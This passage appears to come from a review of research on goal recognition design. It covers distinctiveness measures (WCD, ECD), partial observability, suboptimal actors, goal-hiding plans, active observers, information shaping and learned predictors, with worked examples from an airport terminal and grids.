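| Boxworld, 5 goals | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

In the grid navigation domain, a step fails 10% of the time, as in the terminal example above, so the fall from 4.4 to 3.3 and then 2.2 corresponds to four hidden squares, then three, then two. With the coloured blocks, only ECD improved, so a designer who looked at WCD alone would have seen no reason to block anything.

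Blocking one action reduced WCD in five of the 22 problems and ECD in eight. Neither measure improved in Boxworld, the uncoloured blocks domain or Room, a grid domain in which the effects of a move vary from square to square. In these domains each goal has only one or two optimal policies, so blocking any action that matters would raise the expected cost of reaching some goal, which the rules forbid in order to protect the actor.

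The old and new versions of WCD differed in four problems, by at most 0.8 (7.3 against 8.1). The old method timed out on five of the 22 problems even with one blocked action, so it is unclear how often the two would differ on harder problems. The new method was up to three orders of magnitude faster because it handles all the goals at once instead of pair by pair. For one grid with two blocked actions, the time fell from 13,739 seconds to 5. In Boxworld, the new method was often little or no faster, and the largest problem took more than 13 hours with either method.

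### When the observer cannot see actions

A camera or location tracker shows where someone is, but not where she was trying to go. When actions have certain outcomes, an observer can usually infer the action from the change of position, but this inference fails when outcomes are uncertain. *Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* (Wayllace, Keren and colleagues, 2020) considers an observer who cannot see actions and can only partly see states. Keren, Gal and Karpas all worked on this paper, which opens with the example of Harry Potter's map of Hogwarts.

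In this model the actor knows exactly where it is, but several states may look the same to the observer. The observer notices only a change from one observation to another. If the actor moves between two states that look alike, the observer sees nothing and cannot even count the moves. A goal stays on the observer's list after an action if any of the following holds:

- The observation did not change.
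- The action is optimal for that goal.
- An actor with that goal could have produced the same change by an optimal action from another state that looks the same.

Once a goal is off the list, it never returns.

In the paper's example, an actor starts at $S_0$ and wants to reach either $g_0$, which is next to $S_1$, or $g_1$, which is next to $S_2$. An actor heading for $g_0$ tries to reach $S_1$ and succeeds 90% of the time, and one heading for $g_1$ tries to reach $S_2$ and succeeds 80% of the time. An actor that fails ends up in the other state and needs an extra action to cross over. Seeing the first action would reveal the goal, but the observer cannot see actions or tell $S_1$ from $S_2$, so the goal stays hidden until the actor reaches it. An actor heading for $g_1$ needs one action to leave $S_0$, an extra one 20% of the time, and one to enter $g_1$, so the expected WCD is 2.2.

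The designer can then use state sensor refinement, which gives a state its own observation. In earlier work on actions with certain outcomes, sensor refinement applied to actions. If the designer refines $S_1$, the observer can tell it apart from $S_2$. An actor in the wrong state now reveals its goal by crossing to the other, so the observer always knows the goal after the second action and WCD falls to 2.0.

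These figures include the action that reveals the goal, although the paper's formal definition leaves it out. In her dissertation, Wayllace gives the first value as 1.2, and by the same count the second would be 1. Better sensors cannot reduce the second value further, because the observer can already see every state. The first move still fits both goals, since either actor might have landed in either state.

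Wayllace and colleagues tested the method on 40 problems from five domains. Four of the domains resembled those of 2017, and the fifth was a computer network in which an attacker with stolen credentials tries to reach particular files. The designer could remove actions, refine states or do both. One change reduced WCD in 83.3% of problems, and two changes reduced it in 97.2%. With three changes, only 64% of the problems finished within two days, but WCD fell in all of those that finished.

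Sensor refinement reduced WCD in 78.9% of cases and action removal in 56.8%. The largest reductions were from 79 to 38 with refinement and from 79 to 48 with removal. Combining the two did better than using either alone in 15.8% of cases. Refinement's advantage over removal may come partly from how the researchers set up the tests. In the grids, for example, they reduced visibility themselves by merging up to four neighbouring squares into one observation, which created an obvious fault for refinement to repair.

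### Actors who make a few mistakes

*Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022) combines uncertain outcomes with a suboptimal actor, the combination missing from the survey's table. The actor follows a fixed policy that is certain to reach its goal eventually, but up to $u$ of the policy's actions may be suboptimal. This limits the number of suboptimal actions but not their total cost, although the program also excludes policies that cost more than five times the optimum.

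The model also gives each action separate costs for the actor and the observer. An actor may care about energy, while an observer who wants early recognition cares about how many actions the actor takes before its goal is recognized. WCD in this model is a sum of the observer's costs, although in the experiments every action has a cost of 1 for both.

Allowing mistakes breaks the all-goals method. Suppose one action leads from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and another leads back, and each is optimal for one of two goals and an allowed mistake for the other. Both actions keep both goals possible, so a search for the highest expected cost will alternate between them forever and give an infinite WCD. But no allowed policy contains both actions, because an actor that followed it would never reach a goal. Wayllace and Yeoh therefore track the policies that are still possible, instead of the goals, and evaluate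 each policy only on the states it can reach. Policies that share all their hidden behaviour need only one evaluation.

Planning for mistakes can change which design is best. In one of their examples, an actor lands in one of two states that look the same, and both lead directly to its goal. An optimal actor would go straight to the goal, so a designer who assumes optimal behaviour has no reason to block movement between the two states. A careless actor might cross to the other state first, which raises WCD to 1.5. Blocking both crossings reduces it to 1.1 without hindering an optimal actor.

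Wayllace and Yeoh ran experiments on 39 problems, with a limit of 52 hours. The table shows how many problems had a lower WCD after redesign.

| Observer and kind of change | Mistakes allowed | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees everything, action removal | 1 | 20 | 20 | 23 |
| Sees everything, action removal | 2 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| Sees states partly, action removal | 1 | 22 | 26 | 22 |
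| Sees states partly, action removal | 2 | 15 | 20 | 17 |
| Sees states partly, sensor refinement | 1 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Sees states partly, sensor refinement | 2 | 11 | 15 | 14 |

Some counts are lower when the designer may make three changes because fewer of those runs finished in time. With one mistake allowed, using a single well-placed sensor to refine one state reduced WCD in 18 problems, and in 12 of them it reduced WCD as much as making every state visible.

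The main obstacle is the number of policies, which ranged from 12 to 527,866 per problem. Wayllace and Yeoh's shortcuts made the search up to six orders of magnitude faster, but it still finished only the smallest of the Room problems, because a single action there can lead to as many as six states. They conclude that no exact method can avoid going through the policies one by one. They suggest instead a measure that would depend only on the actor's current state and its relation to the start and the possible goals, regardless of the route taken.

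## Hidden goals, intervening observers and the challenges the survey named

The survey ends with four tasks for future research: studying the relationship between actor and observer more closely, developing methods that combine offline and online design, modelling actors with incomplete information, and bringing GRD to real applications. The last task would need methods that can handle many more possible behaviours and designs. Researchers have since made the most progress on speed, but nobody seems to have combined offline and online design yet.

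### Actors who want to stay hidden

In most GRD models the actor ignores the observer, but an actor that dislikes being watched can use the same tools. The WCD calculation also produces plans, which the managers of the open terminal can use to decide where to put the fountain. A passenger who values her privacy can follow one of those plans as her route.

In *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016) studied settings where the actor sees everything but the observer's sensors are incomplete and sometimes wrong. They proposed a variation of WCD for these settings, where the actor can also hide by choosing actions that the observer misses or confuses with others.

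An attacker may also adapt to the observer's defences. Keren and colleagues describe how Ang and colleagues (2017) modelled this as a security game in which attackers try to obscure their targets and the observer removes actions to detect them early. Ang and colleagues score the observer's strategy by a min-max value, assuming the attacker makes the best possible reply. They find the best strategy with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some choices are all-or-nothing, such as whether to block a corridor.

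Masters and Sardina (2019) use probabilities where WCD requires certainty. The survey describes their method as a heatmap that gives the probability of each goal at every point the actor might pass. They also calculate a radius around each goal within which that goal is always the most probable. An actor can use the map to plan the path least likely to expose its goal before it gets there. An observer can use the map to see how close someone could get to a target before that target becomes the most probable goal.

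In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) also present a single method that can produce either plans that hide a goal from a partly informed observer or plans that such an observer can easily understand.

A designer can also help the actor hide its goal, as in the "goal privacy" objective of Pozanco and colleagues. Raising WCD would not be enough, because the open terminal already has the highest possible WCD for optimal actors, yet passengers who turn early still reveal their gates. In the block-stacking problems that Pozanco and colleagues' program could improve, the number of moves that every optimal actor makes before its goal can be revealed rose from an average of 2.4 to 4.4.

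Masters and Vered (2021) review 20 assumptions behind goal recognition in *What's the Context?* They point out that labels such as "unaware" and "deceptive" describe what the observer believes about the actor. An observer that always assumes an unaware actor is easy to deceive. They also note that researchers usually judge an actor's rationality by the observer's cost model. A passenger who walks an extra ten metres to avoid a crowd may be acting optimally by her own standards, but a model that counts only distance would exclude her route from the legal plans.

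In more recent work, the observer influences the actor with rewards, which, unlike barriers, leave every action available. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025), a leader offers side payments so that different types of agent will behave differently, even if the leader sees only part of what they do. An organisation might use such a method to distinguish employees from intruders. There still seems to be no GRD model for an observer who does not know whether the actor is cooperative, indifferent or hostile.

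### Observers who act during recognition

The observer has different powers in each of the survey's three online entries. Bisson and colleagues (2011) let it change a feature of the environment to provoke an opponent. The observer has to know how the opponent would react under each possible intention, and it chooses the change that should reduce its uncertainty most. Mirsky and colleagues (2018) let the observer ask the actor questions, which it chooses based on how likely the goals are and how much information it expects to gain.

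*Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) lets the observer both sense and act. The method relies on landmarks, which are facts that must hold at some point in every plan for a goal. For example, if passengers for one gate have to collect a key, holding the key is a landmark for that gate. The observer looks for the landmark that best separates the remaining goals, plans how to check it, and drops the goals that do not match what it finds.

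Gall, Ruml and Keren (2021), in *Active Goal Recognition Design*, criticise this rule because it ignores urgency. Suppose one check would settle whether the actor wants goal A, and another would do the same for two other goals. Shvo and McIlraith's observer would choose the second check, even if the first was its only chance to identify A before the actor reached it.

Gall and colleagues illustrate their own version with a toddler running towards a sand pit and a dangerous slide that lie in the same direction. A playground designer could have built a wall between the two so the child would have to choose a side early. Without a wall, her caregiver can step into the path and make her go left or right.

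### Active goal recognition design

In active goal recognition design (AGRD), the observer and the actor take turns, and each sees what the other has done. The observer can make a change or do nothing. A change may block some optimal plans, but each goal that is still possible must keep at least one plan of the original cost. The actor behaves optimally and does not anticipate later changes. If the observer blocks the actor's route, the actor switches to another optimal plan.

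The observer starts with a probability for each goal and updates them after every action. Gall and colleagues assume that an actor is equally likely to follow any optimal plan for its goal, whereas ECD gives equal weight to each optimal next action. The two assumptions give different results even in the open terminal. Of the fifteen shortest routes to each gate, ten begin with at least one step forward, six with at least two, three with at least three and one with four. If all fifteen routes are equally likely, a passenger stays unrecognised for an average of 20/15, or 1.33, steps, compared with an ECD of 0.94.

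To choose a change, the observer looks ahead. Let $s_a$ be the state after the observer's action $a$, and $s_{ab}$ the state after the actor replies with $b$. While more than one goal is possible, the value of state $s$ is

$$e(s) = \min_a \sum_b P(b \mid s_a)\, e(s_{ab}).$$

Once only one goal remains, the value is a score $\rho(s)$ that the designer chose. The formula uses a minimum for the observer, who wants a low score, and an average for the actor, who is not playing against the observer.

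Gall and colleagues chose a new score because they found fault with both WCD and ECD. Wayllace and colleagues had introduced ECD partly because of the same objection to WCD. In Gall and colleagues' example, goals B and C share a long path, and one route to B runs through goal A. If that route were blocked, an actor heading for A would reveal its goal with its first step. WCD would stay the same because B and C would still share their long path, but ECD would fall by a third if the goals were equally likely. Au (2022), in *Extended Goal Recognition Design with First-Order Computation Tree Logic*, makes a related criticism, that WCD may give a designer no useful guidance when some goals are too hard to tell apart.

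ECD has a different weakness. It does not account for how much time the observer has left. In another example, goal A is three actions away and goal C is four. An actor heading for either one may reveal its goal with its first action or only with its third. The third action is too late for A because it completes the plan. Yet ECD gives the same score to removing the late-revealing route to A as to removing the one to C.

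Gall and colleagues instead use the fraction of its plan that the actor has completed when the observer recognises its goal. The first change reduces this fraction from 2/3 to 1/3 for an actor that wants A. The second reduces it from 1/2 to 1/4 for an actor that wants C, so the observer should make the first change. In the open terminal, the average passenger has completed 39% of her route when she reveals her gate. With the fountain in place, she has completed 17%. Other scores may suit other observers. For example, a wildlife photographer who wants to know which stream an animal will drink from might prefer to maximise the time left for setting up a camera.

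The observer also needs time to carry out a change. On a grid where it must stand next to a square to block it, the square whose blocking would reveal the most may be too far away to reach in time, so a nearer one becomes the better choice. The algorithm accounts for this because it simulates both agents' moves.

This look-ahead takes a lot of computation because the algorithm explores the whole tree of possible changes and replies, makes the best change, watches the actor's next move and starts again. Gall and colleagues tested it on grids with two to four goals, where running time grew exponentially with the depth of the tree. The tree can be no deeper than the length of the shortest route to the second-furthest goal, which was at most five in their experiments and would be six in the airport terminal. They did not report how much sooner the observer recognised goals by intervening.

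AGRD moves design online but doesn't combine it with offline design, since the observer takes the initial layout as given. A combined method would account for possible later interventions when choosing the layout, and would weigh adding a wall against relying on a caregiver's attention. The closest approach may be Goal Elicitation Planning (Amos-Binks and Cardona-Rivera, 2020), which Gall and colleagues discuss. In it, the observer prepares a set of plans in advance and picks one when the actor starts, but still makes all changes online and cannot revise the chosen plan.

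Work since then has made active observers more practical. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of exploring them all. Gall and colleagues had suggested the same technique for AGRD. In grid tests, its observer did much better than a passive one and about as well as a method designed for the grid. The observer gathers information about the actor but does not redesign the setting.

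### Choosing what the actor knows

An actor's behaviour depends on what it knows, so an observer can influence that behaviour by revealing information. *Information Shaping for Enhanced Goal Recognition of Partially-Informed Agents* (Keren, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a visually impaired person in a kitchen with a hot oven. If a sound signals the heat, someone who wants the cupboard may keep away from the oven. Anyone who still approaches the oven probably wants to reach it, so the system can react sooner.

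In their model, the observer knows everything about the environment except the actor's goal. Before the actor starts, the observer may reveal a limited number of true facts to it. The observer can also extend the actor's sensing range, for instance by letting it notice a danger from two squares away instead of one.

Their worked example is a grid with hidden pits and monsters. The actor feels a breeze next to a pit and smells a stench next to a monster, but cannot tell which direction either comes from. When planning, it assumes unknown squares are safe if this gives it a shorter route, but it only enters squares it knows are safe. With no help, an actor heading for either goal may go up two squares, feel a breeze, go back one and step right. There it senses both dangers and stops. It has made four moves without revealing its goal, so WCD is 4.

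| What the observer reveals | WCD |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| One square in the bottom row is safe | 0 |
| That square and one in the left column are safe | 4 |
| Everything | 4 |

The first fact makes the route to the right more attractive to an actor with the second goal, but an actor with the first goal still goes up. The second fact makes going up attractive for both goals again. More information can therefore make recognition harder, which violates one of pruned-reduce's conditions, that no modification creates a new non-distinctive path. Keren and colleagues developed another way to discard useless options and proved when it is certain to keep at least one of the best solutions. In tests on standard benchmarks, they reduced WCD by revealing information.

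The method needs a precise model of how the actor fills gaps in its knowledge. In the example, the effect of each fact depends on the actor's optimism and on how it chooses between equally good plans. A designer could read these rules from a robot's program, but would have to estimate them for a person.

The survey called for more than this model provides, namely actors who also have incomplete information about other actors, in settings with uncertain outcomes and noisy sensors. Wayllace and Yeoh's 2022 model covers uncertain outcomes but does not give the actor incomplete information. No GRD method seems to cover all of these. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) also studies how a designer can convey hidden facts, through the form of an object, but the designer already knows the user's goal, so there is no goal to recognise.

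### Larger settings and other objectives

Pozanco and colleagues made redesign faster by reversing the usual order and planning first. Their program uses a planner to find the optimal plans for every goal, then tries removing only actions that occur in those plans. It finds WCD by comparing how the plans begin, so it doesn't have to run the planner again for each layout.

They compared it with the 2014 program on 300 new environments, because they could not obtain the original test problems. On problems that both could improve, the new program took an average of 1.1 seconds in the grid with keys, compared with 119.9 for the old one, and 8.1 seconds in grid navigation, compared with 345. But within 15 minutes it improved only about 16% of problems for the recognition objectives, and neither program reduced WCD in any logistics problem. Some grids have so many optimal plans that listing them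 used up all the available time. The program also keeps at most 1,000 plans, so in such settings it could miss a long shared path and report a WCD that is too low.

Because the search does not depend on WCD, a designer can use it for other objectives. Four of Pozanco and colleagues' eight objectives concern the actor's distance from particular places. An airport might want passengers to pass close to shops, and an evacuation planner might want people to keep away from danger. On the airport grid, removing two moves can make a passenger heading for the left-hand gate stay as near as possible to the right-hand gate, reducing her average distance from it from 5 moves to 3.86. The program improved 27.5% of problems for the distance objectives.

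Au's *Block-Level Goal Recognition Design* (2024) changes what the program searches through by grouping closely related modifications into blocks, which can contain smaller blocks. A designer could then rearrange a whole region in one step and adjust the details later.

### Learning to predict WCD

*Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* replaces most of the WCD calculation with a prediction. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues generated 150,000 random grids, calculated the WCD of each, and trained a neural network to estimate WCD from the layout. On 13×13 grids, the network's mean squared error was about 0.18, or a typical error of around 0.4 steps. The program uses the network to find the square where a change should reduce WCD most, makes the change and repeats.

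On 6×6 grids with optimal actors, the learned method reduced WCD about as much as older methods. With the largest budget, it took 0.2 seconds, while an exhaustive search took about 2 seconds. On 13×13 grids, neither the exhaustive search nor pruned-reduce finished any problem within an hour. The learned method reduced WCD further than greedy methods, which make the best single change at each step. It also worked when the designer could remove obstacles as well as add them, and in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, where the goals are recipes and the designer moves objects in the kitchen.

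The faster method loses the original guarantee, partly because the network only estimates WCD. The definition of WCD also changes, because Kasumba and colleagues model an agent as a fixed rule that chooses one action in each situation, and they count the actions that are the same for every goal. In the open terminal, WCD would be 0 under a rule that always turns first, and it would equal the original value of 4 only under a rule that always walks forward first.

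The advantage is that the rule can come from real behaviour. In the first of two experiments, 200 online workers each played 15 navigation games on 6×6 grids. A network trained on most of their moves correctly predicted 84% of the next moves of workers it had not seen. A model that assumed people take a shortest route predicted 71% correctly. Kasumba and colleagues conclude that people depart significantly from optimal behaviour, but some of the second model's errors may come from people who took a different shortest route from the one it chose.

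For the second experiment, the researchers made up to 20 changes to each of 30 random grids. Another 200 workers saw either the original grids or versions redesigned by one of three methods. The researchers then counted the moves that workers with different goals had in common. The method that used the learned model of human behaviour generally produced the least overlap, and a recognition program could infer workers' goals more accurately from the beginnings of their routes.

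This is direct evidence that redesign can make real people's goals easier to recognise, and Kasumba and colleagues believe it was the first such test with human subjects. But the conditions were favourable. Twenty changes are a lot on a board of 36 squares, and the method limits the number of changes but lets the shortest routes get longer. The recognition program also used the same model of human behaviour that had guided the redesign.

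A revised version, *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning*, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025. It is the clearest recent advance on the challenge of scale that the survey named. In the 2024 version, Kasumba and colleagues warned that better models of human behaviour could also support unethical surveillance.

### People and robots in the same space

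The survey singled out human-robot communication as a promising application. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes a program that rearranges a shared workspace so that a robot can predict what a person is reaching for. The program scores each layout by how clearly the person's movement so far favours the true goal over the others, and it penalises wrong predictions.

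The underlying formula gives a goal a lower probability the more steps the person's movement adds to the shortest route there. In the open terminal, a step to the left adds nothing to a route to the left-hand gate and two steps to a route to the right-hand gate. If the gates were equally likely at first, the formula would give the left-hand gate a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. Under WCD, the gate would count as known at this point, but the formula leaves a 12% probability for the right-hand gate because a passenger may wander off the shortest route.

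*Improving Human Legibility in Collaborative Robot Tasks through Augmented Reality* (2023) adds virtual obstacles that a person sees through an augmented-reality display. A team could rearrange these for each task without moving furniture. The paper proposes two experiments with people to test the idea but reports no results.

Several projects from 2026 improve recognition without changing the setting. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns from demonstrations how agents pursue each goal, including agents with systematic biases. *WoRD* (2026) estimates a moving agent's goal from noisy measurements and uses WCD to explain why routes to different goals may look the same for a long time.

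Researchers have also done applied work on airports, the survey's example. The Yeoh Lab's *goal recognition* page lists DRAGON-V, a 2020 system that displays information about aircraft to help air traffic controllers prevent runway incursions. Its full name includes detecting and recognising the goals of airplanes. There appears to be no published case of anyone using GRD to redesign a working airport, home or computer network.
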